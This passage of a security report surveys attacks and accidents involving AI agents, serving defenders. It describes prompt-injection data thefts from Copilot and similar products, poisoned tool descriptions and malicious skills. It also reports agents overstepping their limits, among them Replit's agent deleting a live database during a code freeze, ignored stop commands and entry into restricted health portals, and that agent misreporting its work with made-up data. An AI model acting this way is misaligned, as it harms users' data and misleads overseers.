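| GitHub | Private repositories | A public bug report | A public code change |
| ForcedLeak | Customer records | A web form | An expired domain on the approved list |
| ShareLeak | Customer records | A SharePoint form | An email |

This is a useful threat model because a developer can apply it without predicting what an attacker will write. But the email assistant that was asked whether Amy had replied about a contract shows how hard it is to remove any of the three.

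An email assistant needs some private data to work, but the developer can limit how much it can read. To answer the question about Amy, the assistant needs her messages but not the user's password resets. With only those messages available, an attacker who took over Amy's account and sent a hostile message from it could steal the user's correspondence with her but little else. Giving an agent only the access its task needs is called least privilege, and it limits the damage from a theft without preventing it.

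The developer could instead try to remove untrusted content by letting the assistant read only mail from colleagues. That would exclude an email like the one in EchoLeak, but it would also exclude Amy's emails if she works for another company. Some untrusted content would still reach the assistant, because colleagues forward messages from outsiders and the assistant's stored notes may contain part of a stranger's old email.

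Removing the assistant's ability to send data out is often the most practical choice. The assistant could read Amy's message and draft a reply, which the user would check and send. But it is hard to find every route by which data can leave. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot could leak data just by displaying an image, so the developer would have to block images and links to outside sites as well as obvious tools like email. The protection also depends on the user reading the drafts, because approving them all unread effectively lets the assistant send email itself.

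### Harms outside the three elements

An assistant that cannot send data out can still delete or change what it can access. The security company Intruder lists a command-injection flaw in Microsoft Copilot that let an attacker tamper with data but not read it. The flaw's severity score was 7.5, the same as ShareLeak's, so the people who rate such flaws can consider tampering as serious as theft.

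An agent with access to a payment or booking system can also lose money. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (December 2025) described a test travel-booking agent that leaked credit card details and booked a trip for $0. Preventing the free trip would have required limiting the agent's ability to change the price, because protecting the card details would not have prevented the booking.

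Other attacks don't need to leak private data, because they change only the advice a user receives. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies, across 14 industries, that could bias an assistant's recommendations. In its hypothetical example, a finance chief asks an assistant to compare cloud suppliers and gets a detailed report that favours one of them. Unlike the product attacks above, these prompts came from companies, not from researchers' tests. The count doesn't show whether anyone acted on biased advice.

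Willison's model also doesn't cover mistakes that an agent makes on its own, which caused most of the real harm that Wang and colleagues catalogued. It is best understood as a test for one danger, the theft of data through injected text.

### What a CVE changed

Cloud companies used to say little about flaws they had found and fixed on their own servers, because customers had nothing to install. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft announced that it would issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers didn't need to act. New rules for the CVE programme encouraged this for any flaw that could cause significant harm. In its advisory for EchoLeak, one such flaw, Microsoft tells customers that they have nothing to do and that the CVE exists for transparency.

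A CVE record gives a prompt injection flaw in a particular product an owner, a severity and a date, so outsiders do not have to rely on what vendors and discoverers choose to announce. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the public record for ShareLeak, shows that Microsoft published the entry on 22 January 2026 and that an attacker needed no account. Two days later the US cybersecurity agency CISA added that it knew of no exploitation, but that attackers could automate the attack. According to *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*, an article reposted by diyhaven858, Capsule found the flaw in November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026.

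The records are much less helpful for understanding what went wrong. The description in ShareLeak's record doesn't mention agents or prompts, and Capsule published its account only in April. Microsoft classified ShareLeak as command injection but put EchoLeak in a different weakness category, as GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* shows, so someone who searched by category for one could easily miss the other. Because Microsoft runs the software itself, the ShareLeak record also gives no version number, and customers can't check the repair as they would for a program on their own computers.

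CVEs also do not give a reliable count of such flaws. Capsule found a similar weakness in Salesforce's Agentforce, and Salesforce fixed it without assigning a CVE, according to the same reposted article. The severity score measures how much damage an attack could do, so EchoLeak could receive 9.3 with no known victims.

### Why the leaks kept coming back

A patch can permanently close one route for stealing data. EchoLeak depended on a chain of weaknesses, so Microsoft could stop that attack by fixing any essential one. Some were ordinary software problems that engineers know how to repair, such as an approved service that passed data on. Another was the model's tendency to follow instructions in text from outsiders, which no patch has removed, although newer models resist better.

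Fixes to filters can also be very narrow. The security company Zenity reported an earlier flaw in Copilot Studio, which Microsoft rated critical and fixed within two months. According to Zenity's *AgentFlayer*, the original attack no longer worked when the researchers tested the fix, but Microsoft seemed mainly to have taught a filter to recognise that particular text. The researchers inferred this without seeing inside Microsoft's system, and they warned customers against assuming that their agents were now safe.

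Later discoveries support that warning. Like ForcedLeak, the Agentforce weakness that Capsule found involved a public form for potential customers, but the data left by email, which an approved list of web domains does not block. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) records that Varonis found SearchLeak, a flaw that could expose emails and login codes through a specially made link. In August, Varonis followed this with CoSnitch, which combined hostile links with text planted in Copilot's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. Microsoft patched both.

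On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The research team behind EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, found them. Each attack began with an email that the victim never had to open (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Microsoft patched all three, and Cato knew of no affected customers, but the researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made."

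Repeated discoveries in Copilot suggest that its defences had not removed the underlying problem, though they don't prove that it is worse than other products, since it is widely used and attracts many researchers. Gruss had argued in 2025 that removing the problem would require redesigning how agents are built. Until then, a company that installs every patch still has to plan for the possibility that its assistant will follow instructions in a hostile email.

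## What happens when an agent installs a hostile tool or add-on?

An attacker who persuades someone to install a hostile tool doesn't need the model to mistake a stranger's text for an instruction, as happened in the Copilot and Agentforce data thefts. The user has chosen the tool and wants the agent to use it, so a model that follows its user's wishes also carries out the plan of the tool's author. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, hostile components caused harm more often than any other root cause.

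### What an add-on brings with it

Nearly all software contains parts that other people wrote, which arrive through what security researchers call the supply chain. Attackers have long slipped harmful code into it. Agents add to the risk because an add-on for an agent can do harm through its text as well as its code.

One kind of add-on is an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. Kanellopoulos explains in *Tool Metadata Poisoning* that the agent's software gets a list of tools from the server, each with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. The model uses the descriptions to decide which tool to call and what data to pass to it. A hostile author can therefore write a description that leads the model to hand over data the tool doesn't need. Chu points out that a hostile server looks just like a legitimate one to the agent.

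Skills rely on text even more, since they are mainly instructions. Many also include scripts, and a skill runs with whatever access the agent has. An extension adds an agent to another program, such as a code editor, and its code can start the agent with a prompt the user never typed.

### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, that programmers can add to the editor Visual Studio Code as an extension. In July 2025, AWS released version 1.84.0 of the extension, which contained an outsider's code. According to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*, the code included a prompt with instructions for an agent to delete files and cloud resources.

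The attacker got in through an ordinary security mistake. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's build system held an access token with excessive permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the next release automatically included that code. Someone who claimed responsibility said the attack began on 13 July, four days before the release, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

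AWS found no harm to customers. The public vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), describes code that would have called Amazon Q's command-line agent when the editor loaded the extension, but the attacker's syntax error made the call fail. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but that figure doesn't show how many received version 1.84.0.

Unnamed security researchers reported the problem. AWS mentioned only an attempted change to the code in its first bulletin, but confirmed in an update two days later that the malicious code had reached users. It replaced the credentials, withdrew the affected version and released a clean one, 1.85.0.

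### postmark-mcp, September 2025

A package called postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a service that delivers email for other companies' applications. Its author published it on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The first 15 versions worked as promised, but the next, 1.0.16, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the author's server.

The security company Koi found the change with its monitoring software. The package's author used a real name and had a record of legitimate projects, so checking their reputation would probably have raised little suspicion. But Postmark had nothing to do with the package and had never published an MCP server on npm. A user who looked for the tool in Postmark's documentation would not have found it.

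Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week. It guessed that a fifth of these were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations losing between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. These numbers are weak evidence of harm. *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (ThaiCERT) gives a total of about 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared, and one organisation can download a package many times. OSV's public malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), confirms that version 1.0.16 stole email, but neither Koi nor Postmark names a victim.

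The developer did not reply when Koi contacted them, but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations but left existing copies running. Postmark could only warn people to remove the package, check their email logs and replace any passwords they had sent by email.

### OpenClaw's skills, 2026

OpenClaw is a personal agent that people connect to their mail, calendars and messaging apps. Its users share add-ons, called skills, through a marketplace called ClawHub. In an audit published at the start of February 2026, Koi researcher Oren Yomtov used his own OpenClaw agent to help check all 2,857 skills then on offer, and found 341 malicious ones (Koi, 2026). Of these, 335 apparently came from one campaign. Most posed as useful tools, with instructions that included installing a supposed prerequisite, which was actually a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

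By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills in a marketplace of more than 10,700. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* links its higher total to 12 accounts and reports that anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish. The security company Snyk found critical flaws in 283 of 3,984 skills, according to TechInformed, but a flaw that exposes passwords may be a careless author's mistake rather than an attack. The malicious skills came from real attackers, unlike the demonstrations on Copilot, but the number of victims remains unknown.

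OpenClaw responded in February by sending every skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. ClawHub blocks skills the scan finds malicious, adds warnings to suspicious ones, and rescans all active skills daily. OpenClaw called this "not a silver bullet", because a skill without malware can still contain plain-language instructions that direct an agent to do harm.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Some delivered ordinary malware, but another posed as a financial adviser and directed the agent to recommend products through links that paid the skill's publisher. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

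In June, OpenClaw added a scanner from NVIDIA that looks for hidden instructions and for differences between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour. A separate AI agent now weighs the results of three scanners and rates each skill clean, suspicious or malicious. It rated 206 of 67,453 skill versions malicious and 25,504 suspicious. Because more than a third of the versions are rated suspicious, that warning gives users little help in choosing skills.

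The three scanners also seldom agreed, all flagging the same skill in only 0.69% of cases. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills and NVIDIA's scanner flagged 14, which suggests that they detect different dangers. VirusTotal's 73% isn't a reliable detection rate, because the agent that rated the skills had already seen VirusTotal's results.

### Why resisting prompt injection doesn't help much

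Developers can train a model to be wary of instructions in a web page or an email, but it is harder to make the model wary of a tool's description. The harness supplies that description along with the developer's instructions, and the model needs it to use the tool. Similarly, when a user asks an agent to install a skill, the agent has to follow the skill's setup steps to do what the user asked.

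Wang and colleagues found in matched tests that the difference can be large. They rebuilt 13 situations with a hostile or altered component and ran each one three times with every model.

| Model | Sessions with harm, hostile component | Sessions with harm, control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 73% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 62% | 0% |
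| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with untrusted instructions, so its 62% rate here can't come from a general tendency to follow such instructions. When the group repeated one of the rebuilds 30 times, GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious skill's installer in 28 of the 30 sessions.

However, the percentages are a poor measure of a model's judgment. Two of the rebuilt situations used a mail server that copied every message, much like postmark-mcp, so any email the agent sent counted as harm. GPT-5.6-luna sent mail in all 30 repeats of one of them, but a model that sees only the tool's description can't notice the copying. Like the overall rates from these tests, the percentages also apply only once the agent has encountered the hazard. They do show that a user who installs a hostile component can't count on the model to prevent the damage.

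### Approval by name and approval by hash

Many agents ask for the user's approval before they use a new component. The code editor Cursor did so in 2025, but *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) showed that it tied the approval to the component's name. Someone who could edit a shared project could get a colleague to approve a harmless component, then change what it did. Cursor would run the new version without asking again.

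The three researchers, from the security company Check Point, demonstrated this without real victims and told Cursor on 16 July. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 7.2 out of 10. Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. Since then, Cursor has asked for approval again after any change to a component's configuration, even an added space.

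A program can detect such changes with a hash, a short fingerprint that it calculates from a text or file. A common method, SHA-256, turns an input of any length into 64 letters and digits. The same input always produces the same hash, while changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same SHA-256 hash. An agent's software can store the hash of a tool's description when the user approves it, and then apply a simple rule before each call:

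allow the call only if hash(description now) = hash(description at approval)

Wang and colleagues tested a tool that changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, and in 0 of 16 when it depended on a hash of the tool's description. Sixteen sessions are few, but the difference is very large and has a clear explanation. With a hash, the software only has to detect that the description has changed, and doesn't have to judge whether the new one is dangerous, which the models failed to do.

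A matching hash shows only that the component's text has not changed since the user approved it. If the component was already malicious at that point, as OpenClaw's hostile skills generally were, the hash will still match.

A hash of a tool's description also doesn't detect changes outside the description. The hidden copying in postmark-mcp came from a line of code, and Koi reports that nothing else changed in that version, so the check would probably have missed it. A hash of the whole package would have detected it, but users can't hash the code of a tool that runs on its author's server. Even a complete hash of the skill that posed as a financial adviser would have missed later changes to its list of products, because the skill fetched the list from the publisher's website each time it ran.

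Once the software detects a change, someone has to decide whether to accept it. Most changes are harmless updates, and users who see many requests may stop reading them. Users may also misunderstand what they are accepting. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q's plugins that could let commands in a project's configuration files run after the user agreed to trust the project. A programmer might reasonably have thought they were only agreeing to open it.

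### Registries, signatures and pinned versions

Someone other than the user could check components before anyone installs them. The Model Context Protocol project launched an official registry of MCP servers in September 2025, which lists where to find each server but doesn't host the code (Model Context Protocol, 2025). According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, publishers can prove that they control a web domain before using its name. This check would have stopped postmark-mcp's developer from listing the package under Postmark's domain, but not under a personal account.

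The official MCP registry leaves code scanning to others. Before the launch, one of its maintainers told Socket that scanning and measures against hostile tool descriptions would have to wait for later versions. According to the software vendor Vaquill AI, they had still not arrived in October 2026, when the registry was still a preview that checked who had published a name but didn't scan the code. The maintainers remove malware when someone reports it, but Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* warns users to expect little or no moderation. A listing in the registry is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it may appear.

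Signatures could make a component's origin easier to check. An author signs a tool's definition by combining its hash with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the key's owner signed exactly that text. For MCP tools, signing is still a proposal. A draft that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, combines signed definitions with a check for later changes. Kanellopoulos has proposed a separate scheme.

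Users can already pin a component, which means telling their software to keep one exact version instead of installing each update. The MCP registry partly supports this because a publisher can't change a version's entry after it is published, according to Model Context Protocol. But the entry may still point to a remote server whose behaviour can change.

These controls would have had quite different effects on the three cases.

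| Control | Amazon Q | postmark-mcp | OpenClaw skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking or signing the publisher's identity | No help, since AWS itself released the version | Would have exposed the false link to Postmark | Would have exposed skills posing as official tools, but few others |
| Pinning a version | Protected users who stayed on an earlier version | Protected users who stayed on an earlier version | No help with skills that were malicious from the start |
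| Scanning before release | Might have found the planted prompt | Might have found the extra line | Catches much known malware, but can miss harmful plain-language instructions |

Pinning also prevents a component from receiving fixes. Anyone who had pinned version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q extension would have kept the malicious code after AWS released the clean version.

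## What did accidents without an attacker add to the threat model?

Most of the real harm in the catalogue by Wang and colleagues happened without an attacker, when an agent deleted or exposed something while carrying out an ordinary task for a well-meaning owner. Scanning, signing and pinning would not have prevented it, because they protect users against people who intend harm. After these accidents, defenders had to ask what an agent could destroy with the access they had given it, even if it never received malicious input.

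### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Replit is a service where people describe the software they want and an agent writes and runs it. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, started using it in July 2025 and was enthusiastic at first. By 17 July he expected to spend $8,000 a month on it, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with made-up data and reports, and he then found that it had deleted his database.

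Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and, according to SaaStr's own account, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only text in the conversation, and nothing in Replit's system enforced it. On 20 July, Lemkin posted that there was no way to enforce a freeze on such services, and the agent broke another one seconds later.

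The agent could reach live data because Replit used a single database for development and for the published application. Programmers normally keep the two apart so that an experiment can't affect customers, and Lemkin's team had assumed that Replit did so. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. This explanation seems to rest partly on the agent's answers to Lemkin's questions, including that it had "panicked instead of thinking", quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Those answers are weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for a failure whether or not it is true.

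The agent was also wrong about the damage. It told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the database and that every version was gone. Lemkin later found that the rollback worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks as covering database changes. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have guessed. A user who believed it could have abandoned recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

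The Stack was sceptical because Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and because "production" seemed an overstatement for a project he had put together so quickly. The second is a fair point about the size of the loss, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent doing development work had deleted data from the production database, and called it unacceptable.

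Masad announced separate databases for development and production, better rollbacks, and a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the separate databases were soon available in a test version. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read a copy of the production database but can't modify the original. The agent can still affect it indirectly, because publishing a new version applies structural changes from the development database, such as deleted tables, to the production database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

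SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is the stronger fix, because it protects the live data even when the agent ignores its instructions.

### A cleanup that deleted a course platform

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers data engineering courses. In February 2026 he was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move another website to Amazon's cloud. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he posted as alexeyondata, shows how several small decisions led to the loss of the whole course platform.

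Grigorev managed his cloud systems with Terraform, a program that builds and deletes them from a written description and lists what it has built in a "state file". Claude Code advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform found no record of the existing systems and started to build duplicates.

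Grigorev stopped the process and asked Claude Code to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old state file to the new computer, and didn't notice that the agent had replaced the current state file with it. The agent then proposed a simpler cleanup, in which Terraform would delete everything listed in its state file. That list now included the course platform. The command deleted two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups.

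Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He has since stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, turned on deletion protection, and set up backups that Terraform does not control.

Grigorev called the incident his own fault. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) explains that Claude Code can ask for permission before it acts, but some programmers save time by letting it work without asking. In this case a request for permission might not have helped. Grigorev saw the agent's proposal, but he shared its mistaken idea of what the command would delete, so the proposal sounded logical and he let it go ahead.

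### An instruction that disappeared

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw assistant to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The same arrangement had worked for weeks in a small test inbox (Goldman, 2026), but in her real inbox the assistant started deleting emails without her approval.

Yue blamed compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier parts of an agent's running text with a shorter version when the text grows too long for the model to read. In a post that Willison quoted, she wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that her original instruction was lost as a result. She sent several messages over about three minutes telling the assistant to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to end it.

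She called it a "rookie mistake", but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had already removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the assistant's settings.

Accounts of the damage differ. Wang and colleagues report more than 200 deleted emails, Goldman describes the loss of the entire inbox, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails. The stated cause is Yue's own diagnosis. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the situation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 30 repeated sessions. This shows that losing an instruction need not lead to deletion. It doesn't contradict Yue, because the model or the way the program shortened the text may have differed from the original incident.

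### Meta and Amazon give their own versions

Two large companies had incidents in which the agent's role was harder to determine. In mid-March 2026, a Meta engineer asked an internal agent for help with a technical problem. Someone followed the agent's advice, and this exposed sensitive company and user data to unauthorised employees. *AI Agents in Production* (Bonner, 2026) reports that the exposure lasted about two hours and that Meta gave it its second-highest internal severity rating.

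Meta confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data and that a human engineer could have given the same bad advice. By this account, a person took the harmful step, so the incident is closer to a chatbot's wrong answer than to the deletions above. It still matters for a threat model, because requiring a person to carry out every change gives little protection if that person trusts the agent's advice without checking it.

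Amazon's dispute began with an event in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system without a colleague's approval. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, which reportedly disrupted a cloud cost-tracking tool for 13 hours.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. It argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. According to GeekWire's summary of the company's post, the disruption affected one service in one region, and no customer had asked about it. The Stack reports that a senior employee had told the Financial Times of two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said it was entirely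 false that a second event had affected its cloud business, but it also began requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping website and app. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was again a user's error, which its systems had allowed to spread too far. Nolan gives both versions, and outsiders cannot settle the matter without Amazon's logs.

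### Health portals in Australia

An OpenAI agent got into several of the Australian government's health portals, including one for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government began investigating in September 2026. Wang and colleagues recreated the incident as a browser task in which the portal had a restricted area and the browser held a saved sign-in. Agents built on five models entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions.

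The rebuild suggests that agents may treat a saved sign-in as permission to use it, though it doesn't establish how the real agent got in. A person who finds a colleague's account still open on a shared computer can usually tell that being able to read the files doesn't mean they're allowed to. A browser agent acts through its user's own sessions, so whoever sets it up has to make that distinction in advance.

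### Why a well-meaning agent belongs in the threat model

Wang and colleagues attribute 23 of the 72 real-world cases of harm to an agent acting on the wrong target, as happened at DataTalks.Club. They attribute another 21 to unchecked authority, where an agent took a drastic step that nobody had to approve. Goal overreach accounts for 10 and ignored instructions for 7.

These root-cause counts are less certain than the finding that most of the cases had no attacker. When the model relabelled the 72 cases blind, it chose the same root cause in only 55. Many accidents fit more than one cause. For example, Replit's agent broke an explicit rule, but it also had access to live data that it didn't need for its development work.

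A threat model built around attackers would have revealed little wrong with the DataTalks.Club setup. Nothing in Grigorev's account suggests that a stranger's text reached the agent, and no data leaked. The danger came from a legitimate request and from access the owner had deliberately granted. In several of these cases, the owner also relied on a safeguard that turned out not to work.

| Case | What the owner relied on | Why it failed |
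|---|---|---|
| Replit | An instruction to change nothing | Nothing outside the model enforced it |
| DataTalks.Club | Automatic backups | The same command deleted them |
| OpenClaw | An instruction to wait for approval | It was apparently lost when the program shortened the text |
| Amazon's Kiro | Review of changes by a colleague | The agent could make changes without it |

Two of the four safeguards were instructions to the model. Instructions can make a mistake less likely, but they don't change what the agent has access to. A more reliable starting point is to assume that the agent will eventually do the most damaging thing its access allows, and to check whether the owner could recover. For Grigorev, that would have meant checking beforehand whether one command could delete both the database and its backups.

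Least privilege therefore serves to limit both what an attacker can steal through an agent, as in the data thefts from Copilot and similar products, and what the agent can break by mistake. Better resistance to prompt injection is no substitute for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in the tests with untrusted instructions, but it still caused harm in 26% of sessions that had a hazard and no attacker.

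### What makes an agent take the harmful step

A matched control can show that a shared database leads to deletions, but not why the agent runs the delete command. The agent may fail to recognise that the database is live, or it may recognise this and run the command anyway. Wang and colleagues tried to separate such explanations by changing one thing at a time.

The researchers gave each of five models the 7 to 11 rebuilt situations in which that model had already caused harm in at least two of three sessions. Most of these situations had no attacker. Because the researchers picked situations that each model handled badly, the rates below don't measure how often agents fail in general. The important result is how far each change lowers them.

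| Change | Sessions with harm, range across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note after each tool result | 83% to 98% |
| A note that states the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |
| The user's rule, restated in the request | 67% to 80% |
| A safe method available but not mentioned | 67% to 100% |
| A safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |

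The note that stated both the hazard and its consequence worked best for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. In the Replit rebuild, this note stated that running the tests would wipe the production database. The neutral note was equally long but didn't mention the hazard, so the interruption alone can't explain the improvement. Stating the consequence also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still caused harm in 58% of sessions when the note gave the fact without the consequence.

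Restating a rule helped much less than the notes did, though the comparison is not exact because the researchers could test restating only in situations that had a rule. A likely reason is that a rule such as "change nothing in production" helps only if the agent realises that its next step would change production, and running a project's tests, for example, doesn't look like a change to live data.

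Agents often had the information they needed but did not use it. The researchers used another model to read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already read a tool result that showed the hazard. In all 164, the agent acted without first naming the hazard in its own text.

The warnings are more useful as a diagnosis than as a general defence, because somebody must already know about a hazard to write a warning about it. The researchers knew the hazards because they had built the situations, but Lemkin did not know that his databases were shared. Warnings could still work where a tool can detect the danger itself. For example, a database program could report that it is connected to live data and that the next command would erase a table.

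A second experiment tested what caused the harmful step. The researchers took 208 harmful sessions from the five models, cut each one just before the first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again five times. They then repeated this after making a single edit to the text, such as adding a warning or removing the task's time pressure. An edit counted as revealing a cause if it reduced harm by at least half, the reduction was statistically significant, and a neutral note in the same place did not have the same effect.

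They found at least one cause in 118 of the 208 sessions. Some sessions had several causes, so the counts below add up to more than 118.

| Cause | Sessions |
|---|---|
| The task asked for the step or pressed for it | 63 |
| The agent had not seen the hazard | 53 |
| The user had not repeated the rule in the request | 32 |
| The agent followed a third party's text, with no attacker involved | 21 |
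| The agent needed a warning early in the task | 19 |
| The agent followed an attacker's text | 13 |
| The agent needed a warning just before the step | 6 |

At least one of the top two causes applied in 94 of the 118 sessions, so many of these accidents began with an ordinary request that neither the user nor the agent recognised as dangerous. The table also shows that repeating the rule helped in 32 sessions, 13 of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which qualifies the earlier result on rules.

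In another 42 sessions, the model saw the hazard and acted anyway, and no edit halved the harm. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash account for 37 of these, so warnings will be less effective for agents built on either model. A further 14 sessions were slips that the model seldom repeated. These tests did not explain the remaining 34 sessions.

### The same mistakes in shipped products

A commercial product may have better instructions and behave more carefully than the simple agent program used in most of these tests. Wang and colleagues also ran ten of the rebuilt accidents on Codex CLI and Claude Code, unattended and with approval prompts switched off.

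Harm recurred in only one of the ten rebuilt incidents, but in that one it occurred in all three sessions with each product. The incident involved Anthropic's Cowork agent and files in Apple's iCloud. To save space, iCloud can move a file's contents online and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. An agent that reorganises a folder may copy the placeholders to a new location and then delete the originals, as if it had moved the files themselves. In the rebuild, the placeholders passed the check that the user had asked for.

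Neither product caused harm in the other nine. In the Replit rebuild, both stopped and asked for permission because of the code freeze. They also finished at least two-thirds of the tasks in the control versions, so they had not avoided harm simply by doing nothing. But each product had only three sessions per accident, and a mistake that an agent makes in a quarter of sessions has about a 42% chance of not appearing in three.

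Newer models may already avoid the iCloud mistake. At least four of the five earlier models made it in the simple program, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not.

### Ordinary mistakes or a new risk?

There is good support for Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused its December disruption. People deleted production databases long before agents existed, and the repairs at Replit and DataTalks.Club were standard, such as separate databases and independent backups. Tests by Wang and colleagues also support it: differences between the rebuilt situations explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. Most owners are therefore likely to achieve more by correcting a dangerous setup than by switching to another of these models.

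Bonner, who works for the AI security company HiddenLayer, replies that the distinction between user error and agent error is "largely academic" when agents get an engineer's access without the checks that apply to engineers. Kiro was asked to fix a problem and chose to delete the environment, which nobody had told it to do. An experienced engineer might have known which systems were too sensitive for that approach, whereas an agent may have only the information immediately available to it.

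An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warned that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. This is plausible, but it has seldom been the main cause so far. Wang and colleagues attributed only 2 of their 199 cases to a failed attempt at recovery.

The labels given to these events don't resolve the disagreement. An automatic classification in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* lists the AI as the main cause of the Replit deletion, while Amazon names the user in the Kiro case. In both cases, an agent chose a destructive action, and a person or company had given the agent the access it needed to carry it out.

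A direct test of Amazon's claim would expose human engineers and agents to the same hazards. Wang and colleagues removed the hazard in their experiments but tested only agents, so the results can't show whether a person would have done better. Some human engineers would surely have run the tests in the Replit rebuild and wiped the same records.

The hazards are old, but agents change how often people run into them and how much attention people pay at the time. Lemkin could build an application without knowing how its databases worked, so he didn't know what to protect. At Amazon, where managers had set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI tools each week, an engineer told Nolan that people were coming to rely on AI so heavily that they had stopped reviewing the code. An old weakness that a careful engineer would have worked around can do damage when an agent makes the changes and nobody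 checks them.

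## What changed after agents at AI companies acted on outside systems in 2026?

The agents that deleted data at Replit and DataTalks.Club damaged systems their owners had connected them to. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that their agents had acted on outsiders' systems. These agents were not customer products. They were being tested or used internally, often with reduced safeguards. The incidents matter for threat models because the agents reached live systems.

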